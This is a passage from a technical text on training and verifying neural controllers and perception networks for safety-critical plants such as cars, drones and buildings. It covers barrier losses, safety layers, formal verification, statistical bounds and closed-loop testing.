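The closer the plant is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it, so h never drops below zero. In discrete time, the condition is h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s), with γ between 0 and 1. The hinge loss is how much faster h falls than the condition allows.

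For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², a suitable barrier is the distance to a stationary obstacle minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10. If the car brakes at b, then h changes at a rate of −v + vb/5. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

b ≥ 5(1 − 0.5h/v)

| Distance at 14 m/s | h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 40.4 m | None; the car may accelerate at up to 2.2 m/s² |
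| 40 m | 20.4 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 5.4 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0.4 m | 4.9 m/s² |

Suppose a network estimates the distance and the controller brakes only as hard as the condition requires. If the true distance is 40 m and the network estimates 42 m, the controller brakes at 1.0 m/s². Then h falls at 11.2 m/s, which exceeds the limit of 10.2 m/s, so the hinge loss is 1.0. If the network instead estimates 38 m, the controller brakes at 1.7 m/s² and the loss is zero.

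For this controller, the barrier term is half the overestimate in metres. If it were the only term, a network could minimize it by reporting a distance of zero for every image. When it is added to the absolute error with a weight of 16, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the best estimate is the 10th percentile, as with the pinball loss. A designer can thus use the barrier condition to derive an asymmetric loss from a safety requirement, but still has to choose the weight.

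### Penalties, adjusted weights and safety layers

The simplest way to handle a limit is to add a fixed penalty to the training loss. Suppose that letting a flat cool below its minimum temperature saves €3 per degree, and the penalty for x degrees is 1.5x². Training then minimises −3x + 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 1, so the controller lets the flat cool one degree below the limit. A penalty ten times as large reduces the violation to 0.1 degrees but does not eliminate it. A penalty proportional to x would eliminate it, but only if its weight exceeds the saving per degree, which is 3 here and can change from hour to hour.

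The results of the building study by Xu and colleagues look partly like this trade-off. Without safety margins, the two neural controllers had bills 10 to 12 percent lower than ordinary MPC's. When all three controllers had margins, the neural controllers' bills were about 8 percent higher than MPC's. The savings therefore depended on running close to the limits or beyond them. But the controller with the most violations didn't have the lowest bill, so some of its violations probably came from model errors and saved no money.

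The second approach adjusts the weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. In the example, the designer can add a term λx to the loss, start with λ = 0, and after each round of training increase λ by 1.5 times the remaining violation. The violation falls from 1 degree to 0.5, then 0.25, while λ approaches 3, the value of the saving. However, the method controls the violation only on average over the training data, and if no network can meet the limit, λ keeps growing.

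A safety layer works at run time instead. It takes the controller's proposed action u₀ and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to the barrier condition and the actuator limits

If the controller proposes no braking at 40 m, the layer changes this to 1.4 m/s², and if it proposes 3 m/s², the layer changes nothing. For many plants, finding the correction is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

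In *An Adjoint-based Neural Regulator for Real-Time Optimal Control with State Constraints*, Agboola, Tong and Inyang-Udoh (2026) describe two weaknesses of such layers. There may be no action that satisfies both the barrier condition and the actuator limits, and a controller trained without regard to the constraints may need large and frequent corrections. They instead train a network to predict how strongly each part of the state affects future cost. An optimiser then uses this prediction to choose the action and satisfy the constraints in one step. They trained the network without obstacles and added circular obstacles only at run time.

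In a loop with a neural estimator, a safety layer acts on the estimate, so estimation errors can make it accept unsafe commands. If the network reports 42 m when the true distance is 40 m, the layer accepts braking at 1.0 m/s², which is too weak. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* points out that control designs commonly assume the estimator is at least eventually correct. The layer therefore needs a margin for estimation errors, and the quality of its guarantee depends on that margin.

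### Why zero loss is not a proof

If a Lyapunov or barrier loss reaches zero, the condition holds at the sampled states. It may still fail in a small region between them, and the control loop may steer the plant into that region.

Designers often search for such regions during training. They start from random states, follow the gradient towards larger violations, and add the counterexamples they find to the training data. This finds many more violations than random sampling, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), the first stage of training can stop while up to 1 percent of the search's candidate states still violate the condition, and a second stage refines the region.

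If there is a limit on how fast the condition can change, and it holds at a sample with a margin, then it also holds within a certain distance of that sample. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this for a neural estimator in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the condition changes by at most 50 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any state variable. With two state variables, each sample then covers a square 0.004 units wide, so covering a region 2 units wide in each variable takes 250,000 samples. With six state variables, it takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

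Wang and colleagues therefore use the sampled loss only for pretraining, then train the network to satisfy a matrix inequality, a condition on its weights that implies the Lyapunov condition at every state. For an estimator with 576 neurons on an aircraft model, the two steps together took 895 seconds and gave an estimation error of 0.22 m. Training on the matrix inequality from the start took 2,210 seconds and gave an error of 0.27 m. The sampled loss alone took 100 seconds, but gave an error of 1.03 m and no certificate.

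The certificate holds if the linear part of the plant is known and the disturbance changes no faster than a given rate. It covers the estimation error, not the vehicle's position. In simulated drone landings, the tracking error was 0.15 m with the new estimator, 0.57 m with a learned correction for the airflow near the ground, and 2.20 m with a conventional controller alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the certificate from that of the estimator's design.

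### Verifying the trained network

Formal verification checks a condition at every point of a region by computing bounds over small cells. With network A in the linear loop, the next deviation is s′ = 0.5s + 0.07. In the cell from 0.4 to 0.5 m, s′ is at most 0.32, so V(s′) is at most 0.103, while V(s) is at least 0.16. V therefore falls everywhere in the cell. In the cell from 0.15 to 0.20 m, the same calculation gives at most 0.029 for V(s′) and at least 0.0225 for V(s), so the result is inconclusive. The verifier splits this cell in half. The upper half passes, and the lower half needs further splitting. Splitting cannot help between 0 and 0.14 m because the condition is false there.

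For neural networks, the software computes such bounds layer by layer. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses networks that are zero at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, so only the decrease has to be verified. The verification leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease approaches zero and rounding matters. It therefore shows that the plant gets close to its target, but not that it converges exactly.

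A more complicated Lyapunov function doesn't always certify a larger area. In tests on a pendulum, the best type of neural function certified on average 2.5 times as much area as a plain quadratic function. For a vehicle following a circular path, it certified less than half as much as the quadratic.

Yang and colleagues were the first to verify a neural controller and a neural estimator together. They tested two simulated plants, a pendulum whose sensor measures only the angle and a drone in two dimensions that measures distances along six laser beams. Shi and colleagues later trained networks for the same plants with a loss computed from the verifier's bounds over whole cells instead of values at single states. During training, they split the cells that failed. The table gives the certified region as a share of the box of states and estimation errors that Shi and colleagues searched.

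| Plant | Variables in the proof | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle sensor | 4 | 27% | 52% | 94 s, then 5.3 s |
| Drone, laser sensor | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.11% | 8.9 h, then 0.8 h |

The 0.11 percent share has the same volume as a box with sides 43 percent as long as the original's, because volume shrinks quickly with side length in eight dimensions. The original box is also small in practical terms, since it allows the drone to tilt by at most 36 degrees. Even so, the verifier had to examine 2.7 billion cells to certify the drone.

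These proofs apply only to the equations that model the plant. Yang and colleagues assume known dynamics, with uncertainty only about the starting state and the starting estimate, so their proof doesn't cover wind or sensor noise. It also requires a formula for the sensor, which exists for laser distances but not for camera images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a generative model that produces images from states. A proof then depends on how well this model covers real images.

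Another option is to leave the camera out of the verification and assume a limit on the estimation error, as *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does for a taxiing aircraft and a rover. A designer who can't verify a barrier function over the whole region in advance can instead verify it only around the current state while the system runs, as in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025).

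### Bounds from held-out runs and calibrated margins

Statistical guarantees need no equations for the plant or the camera. The designer freezes the network, runs the loop n times in new situations, and counts the share p̂ of runs without a violation. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is at least

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with confidence 1 − δ. If all of 1,000 runs succeed, the true probability is at least 95.2 percent with 99 percent confidence. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as the situations in use. Showing that a failure is very rare takes far more runs.

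Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for a single prediction. The designer computes the frozen network's errors on m calibration examples, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error with rank (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 999 examples and α = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest error. A new error stays within the margin with at least 99 percent probability, however poor the network is. With fewer than 99 examples, no finite margin guarantees this probability.

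The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. It also holds only on average over all situations. If 1 percent of situations involve fog, the margin could fail in all of them and still cover 99 percent of cases.

### Training the model, the controller and the margins together

In the building study, Xu and colleagues combined both kinds of guarantee with joint training of the dynamics model and the neural controller. The training loss consists of the model's error one step ahead, its error over several steps, the squared amount by which predicted temperatures and thermostat settings exceed their limits, and the electricity cost.

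Training starts with the model alone, on the one-step error, and continues until this error stops improving. After that, both networks train together. The one-step error and the other three parts can pull the model in opposite directions. Let g₁ be the gradient of the one-step error and g₂ the gradient of the rest. Whenever the two conflict, meaning that g₁ · g₂ is negative, Xu and colleagues remove the conflicting component from g₂:

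g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

For example, if g₁ is (2, 0) and g₂ is (−1, 3), the corrected g₂ is (0, 3), which no longer works against reducing the one-step error. The corrected g₂ is then multiplied by a coefficient that starts small and rises as long as validation results remain acceptable. The controller receives its own gradient unchanged.

During training, Xu and colleagues recompute a conformal margin for each step ahead in every pass through the data, using the current model's errors. They narrow the temperature limits by these margins and give the margins to the controller as an input. After training, they freeze both networks and compute the final margins from separate data.

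The guarantee covers the next 15 minutes. The real temperatures stay within the original limits if the predicted temperatures stay within the narrowed limits and the prediction errors stay within the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a further set of cases, gives a lower bound μ on the probability that the predicted temperatures stay within the narrowed limits. The prediction errors exceed the margin at most 1 percent of the time, so the real temperatures stay within the original limits with probability at least μ − 0.01, with 99 percent confidence.

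To compare joint with conventional, separate training, Xu and colleagues varied the weights in the loss, which gave 80 joint and 16 separate configurations.

| | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin for the next 15 minutes | 1.67 °C | 1.15 °C |
| Median guaranteed probability | 0 | 0.81 |
| Highest guaranteed probability | 0.003 | 0.86 |
| Margins leave room at every step, one-hour plan | 16 of 16 | 76 of 80 |
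| Margins leave room at every step, two-hour plan | 16 of 16 | 4 of 80 |

The smaller margin helps explain the stronger guarantee. The limits are 5 °C apart, so the conventional model's margin leaves a band 1.7 °C wide, and the predictions for all eight zones must fall inside it at once. Joint training widens the band to 2.7 °C on average. But the jointly trained model's errors grow faster over several steps, and with a two-hour plan its margins usually exceed half the distance between the limits, leaving no permitted temperature. A higher weight on the multi-step error reduced this problem.

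The comparison doesn't show that joint training itself produced the smaller margin. The conventional model was trained only on the multi-step error, while the joint version was also trained on the one-step error, which determines the first margin. A separately trained model with both terms might do as well, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

The guaranteed probabilities also differ greatly from the observed behaviour. With margins, the conventional controller had no violations in the test week, although its guarantee was close to zero. A low guarantee may therefore only reflect a strict test. Even a guarantee of 81 percent for each 15-minute step allows violations in about 18 steps per day.

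The exchangeability assumption may also fail, because Xu and colleagues calibrated the margins on recorded thermostat settings. A designer should therefore recalibrate them on runs with the new controller. Anyone who picks the configuration with the best guarantee out of 80 must also recompute that guarantee on fresh data, because the highest of 80 results is likely to be partly luck.

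## Testing whether the new loss made the loop safer

Most task-aware losses come with no guarantee, and existing guarantees are often too loose to show which of two networks is safer. The designer therefore has to compare the networks in the closed loop. This is hard because harmful events are rare and a new loss often makes the whole system more cautious.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the safety measure before training anything. It could be the share of runs with a collision, or the squared impact speed if severity matters. Also choose the smallest improvement that would justify the extra work, since this determines how many runs the test needs.
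2. Train the standard network and the new one on the same data, with the same architecture and the same number of training steps.
3. Spend the same tuning effort on both. A new loss has at least one extra setting, such as λ. A designer who tries 20 values of it should also try 20 settings of the standard network, for example different learning rates. Keep the tuning scenarios separate from the test scenarios.
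4. Use the same controller for both. Then retune it for each network as a second comparison, because the existing controller may suit the old network's errors.
5. Train several networks per method with different random seeds, and test all of them.
6. Run the closed loop on unseen scenarios. Give every network the same scenarios, with the same random numbers for the weather and the other road users.
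7. Report speed, cost and needless interventions beside the safety measure.

The designer also needs to check that the simulator ranks controllers correctly. In an example from Amad and van der Schaar, two models of a diabetes patient simulate three insulin plans. The model with the smaller prediction error does not show that the adaptive plan is best, while the less accurate model ranks all three correctly. A designer can look for this problem by simulating a few controllers whose real-world ranking is already known.

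### Counting needless interventions

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, point out that a detector can find every dangerous object but also raise many false alarms. They weight each object by its distance from the car, how close it will come and how soon. They use these weights to compute one score for how well the detector finds dangerous objects and another for how far its reports can be trusted. When they compared nine detectors on nuScenes, the best detectors in the official ranking often ranked lower on these scores.

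In a closed loop, the designer can count needless interventions directly. Whenever the simulated car brakes hard, the designer reruns the controller on the true state. If the controller would not have braked, the intervention was needless. To count these interventions, the test must include ordinary scenes, which the aircraft encounters of Corso and colleagues did not.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar comparison to decide when a car should start a safety manoeuvre. The method estimates how much riskier the planned path would be in a plausible alternative scene than in the one the car perceives. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and needless manoeuvres, was double that of the best earlier method.

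### Cheap rivals

A new loss should also beat simpler changes to the standard system. The designer can keep the standard loss but collect more data in dangerous states, which brought most of the gain in the aircraft experiment. The designer can also add a safety margin to the controller, such as subtracting 2 m from every estimated distance, or lower a detector's decision threshold.

Margins and thresholds trade safety against speed or false alarms, so the designer should try several values of each. Suppose a test gave these results:

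| System | Collisions per 10,000 runs | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, no margin | 100 | 10.0 m/s |
| Standard loss, 1 m margin | 70 | 9.8 m/s |
| Standard loss, 2 m margin | 50 | 9.6 m/s |
| New loss, no margin | 50 | 9.5 m/s |

The new loss halves the collisions, but a 2 m margin also halves them and leaves the car slightly faster. If the car with the new loss had averaged 9.9 m/s, no margin in the table would have matched it. In McAllister and colleagues' pedestrian test, the best weighting also slowed the car a little, so the natural comparison is with a standard predictor whose margin is large enough to slow the car equally.

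### The arithmetic of rare failures

That pedestrian test had 11 collisions in 100 runs with standard training and one in 100 with the best weighting. If the two systems were equally safe, a difference this large would arise in about one test in 200 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.005). The weighting was chosen as the best of five alternatives to standard training, and a strict correction for that choice multiplies p by five, to 0.025, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

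The size of the improvement is much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the collision rate is 5.6 to 18.8 percent with standard training and 0.03 to 5.4 percent with the weighting. The true rate may have fallen by a factor of 100 or only 1.6. The result also applies only to one simulated road and, if each method had only one trained network, only to those two networks.

A system that passes every test run can still have a considerable failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The bound is 3 percent for 100 runs and 0.1 percent for 3,000. With one failure, it rises to about 4.7/n. A car would have to drive about three million kilometres without a crash to show, with the same confidence,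 that it crashes at most once per million kilometres.

Comparing two systems takes more runs than bounding one. To detect a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists, which statisticians call 80 percent power.

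| Failure rate, standard loss | Failure rate, new loss | Runs per system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Detecting a halving of the failure rate requires enough runs for the standard system to fail about 45 times, whatever the starting rate. The number of failures is therefore a better indicator of a test's strength than the number of runs.

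Such tests can take a long time. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), driving 36 simulated routes with a single detector took three days on one graphics card. At that rate, 4,700 routes would take more than a year.

Running both systems on identical scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed, because only those with different outcomes affect the comparison. If the standard system fails in 1 percent of scenarios, and the new one avoids half of those failures and adds none, about 1,600 scenarios give 80 percent power. If the new system instead avoids failures in 0.7 percent of scenarios but adds new ones in 0.2 percent, the same power requires about 2,800.

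The designer can also run more of the tests on difficult scenarios. If all failures occur in a known tenth of the scenarios, testing only that tenth raises the failure rates from 1 and 0.5 percent to 10 and 5 percent, and 430 runs are enough. But the new network may fail in scenarios where the old one did not, so some runs should still cover the other nine tenths.

### Why one trained network per method is not enough

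Thousands of test runs can measure one network's failure rate precisely, but training again with the same loss may produce a much better or worse network. Shcherba and colleagues trained three estimators for the ball task on the action loss alone, and only one worked. Testing only that one would have made the loss look as good as the best alternatives.

Suppose a method's networks have an average failure rate p, and their individual rates have a standard deviation σ around it. With k networks and m runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

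σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)

More runs per network shrink only the second term. If p is 5 percent and σ is 2 percentage points, testing one network with 4,700 runs gives a standard error of 2.0 points, almost all of it from the choice of network. Dividing the same 4,700 runs equally among ten networks reduces the standard error to 0.7 points.

Three networks per method are also too few for a simple test that treats each network as one observation. Six networks can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those splits every network in one group beats every network in the other. So even if all three new networks beat all three standard ones, the probability of a separation this clean, in either direction, arising by chance is 10 percent. With four networks per method it is 2.9 percent, and with five it is 0.8 percent.

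Whether a loss is better on average is a separate question from whether a particular network is safe enough to use. A designer who plans to deploy the best of ten networks should choose it using the tuning scenarios, choose a network trained with the standard loss in the same way, and then test both on new scenarios.

### Scores based on a planner

Because closed-loop tests take so long, researchers have looked for open-loop scores that predict the tests' results. Schreier and colleagues computed a detector's open-loop scores in about four minutes, whereas testing it in closed-loop driving had taken three days.

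One family of scores measures how much the detector's errors change a planner's output. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, train a neural planner on recorded driving. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's future positions x. They run it once with the true objects o* and once with the detected objects ô, and add up the differences over the next few seconds:

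PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | ô) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows how PKL differs from average precision, the standard score for detectors. One detector had an average precision of 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving slowly. Its PKL, for which lower is better, was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, because detection errors hardly alter a stationary car's plan.

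PKL does not distinguish harmful changes of plan from harmless ones. In a simplified case where the planner can only brake or continue, suppose it brakes with a probability of 99 percent given the true objects and 50 percent given the detections. The divergence is 0.64. It is also 0.64 if the planner continues with those same probabilities, although the first error may cause a collision and the second a needless stop.

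PKL can also miss a large change. In one scene from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), perception errors made the car brake violently, changing its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from −0.72 to −76.4 m/s³, but PKL did not flag it.

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) object that PKL depends on one neural planner, so a bad score may be caused by the planner, and that most real vehicles use other kinds of planner. They instead learn a cost function from human driving and compute how sensitive the cost is to each road user's predicted position. They then use these sensitivities to weight an ordinary error measure.

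In their example, two predictions for an oncoming vehicle have the same displacement error. One veers into the car's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other veers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The vehicle's true path has a sensitivity of 0.57. Each prediction's weight is 1 plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeds the true path's, so the weights are 1.33 and 1. This version of the formula gives extra weight to the false alarm but none to the prediction that wrongly moves the other vehicle out of the way, even though a car that relies on that prediction may fail to swerve.

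Ivanovic and Pavone did not measure whether their scores predict collisions.

### Correlations with simulated collisions

Schreier and colleagues tested how well similar offline scores predicted driving results. They ran 16 laser-based detectors with the same planner in the CARLA driving simulator. Their planner-based scores measured the distance between the path planned from the detections and the path planned from the true objects.

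| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Change in planned path, average | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in planned path, end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Average precision predicted collisions better than the planner-based scores did, although only the planner-based scores account for the task. Weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Distance weights favour defensive driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route.

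Two features of the test probably raised all the correlations. First, the 16 detectors were eight architectures, each taken from the middle and the end of training, and including the half-trained versions widened the range of quality. Second, Schreier and colleagues computed the offline scores on logs of the same drives in which they counted the collisions. An ordinary open-loop test uses a fixed recording, so it leaves out the states that a detector's own errors lead to.

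Liao and colleagues tested how closely detection scores correlate with the collision rate of a simulated car in a car park. In every run, a pedestrian crossed the car's path, and the car braked fully whenever it detected an object within braking range. A safety-oriented score did best. For each object, it multiplies the share of the object that the predicted box covers in the camera view by a factor that falls below 1 if the box lies farther away than the object. Liao and colleagues average this over the objects and then average the result with the nuScenes detection score. The combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for average precision.

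These correlations come from 12 models with 100 runs each. If the models were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score and 0.21 to 0.91 for average precision, which overlap. But ten of the models were fine-tuned versions of one detector, and five of those ten were trained on a loss that, much like the combined score, rewards covering the object. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect a single difference between two groups of models.

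In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues used the correlation, which they assumed to be −0.8, to estimate that sharing data with roadside sensors would reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The calculation requires the spread in collision rates between better and worse detectors, but they used √5.48 ≈ 2.3, the random variation in a count that averages 5.48. Counts would vary by this much even if every detector were identical, so the estimated reduction does not follow from the correlation. They do state that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

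A score becomes less reliable as evidence once a designer trains a network on it. A detector that learns to place its boxes closer to the car will do well on a score that favours close boxes, whether or not the car hits fewer people. A loss derived from a score therefore needs a test on a different measure.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores

Research on complete driving systems has produced similar findings. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five systems on simulated copies of real traffic scenes. The system with the largest open-loop error also drove worst, but VAD, which had the smallest error, drove worse than UniAD.

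Newer open-loop scores work better than plain distance from a recorded path. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded traffic, scores a four-second path by

no collision × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop driving scores of eight planners. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress part alone and only 0.45 for the collision part alone.

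The closed-loop score penalises slow driving as well as collisions, and all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision part, too narrow a range to compare them well. These results therefore do not show that the collision part is a poor measure of collisions. SafeDrive was best on all three safety parts but came fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. An evaluation of safety should measure collisions directly instead of using a driving score that combines them with progress.

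Driving scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues report that the same planner's score varies by about 5 points across closed-loop tests with different seeds. The second- and third-worst of the eight differ by only 1.8 points. Scores also depend on the test protocol, and one planner scored 65.89 under one protocol and 73.86 under another.

They also cite work at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with the open-loop loss as researchers added data and computing power. This relationship held within one family of networks but not across families. It helps little in comparing two losses, even on the same architecture, because a task-aware loss is designed to change which errors remain for a given average error.

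Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker correlation between offline errors and closed-loop results than earlier studies had. They strengthened it by giving more weight to errors made when the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and computed the variance of its outputs. The correlation rose by more than 13 percent in simulation, and by a larger amount in tests with a small real car. Because the score uses weights they optimised, a designer should check it on new networks before relying on it.

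Guan and colleagues recommend combining at least one test on real recordings with at least one closed-loop test in which other road users react. Open-loop scores help discard poor candidates quickly, but they cannot replace a closed-loop comparison of the best ones, particularly when the candidates were trained with different loss functions.

### Questions for an assessor

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to document their choice of loss function and its link to the performance metrics. An applicant who trains on mean squared error would thus have to explain how it relates to the performance the aircraft needs. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is broader and covers safety requirements, data, validation and the evidence for an overall safety argument.

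An assessor who has to judge a claim that a new loss made a system safer can ask:

1. What is the safety measure, and did the designer choose it before seeing any results?
2. Did the standard network get the same data, training time and number of tuning trials?
3. Does the new loss still win against more data from dangerous states, a safety margin or a lower threshold, at the same speed and the same rate of needless interventions?
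4. How many networks did the designer train with each loss, and how did the worst one perform?
5. How many failures did each system have, and what range of true failure rates fits those numbers?
6. Which results come from a closed loop, and which from recordings?
7. Did the final test use a simulator or a score that had also guided the training?
8. Did the results get worse for any class of road user or any type of situation?
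9. If the designer claims a guarantee, what does it assume, and do the test runs meet those assumptions?
10. Which changes to the controller, the sensors or the area of use would require a new test?
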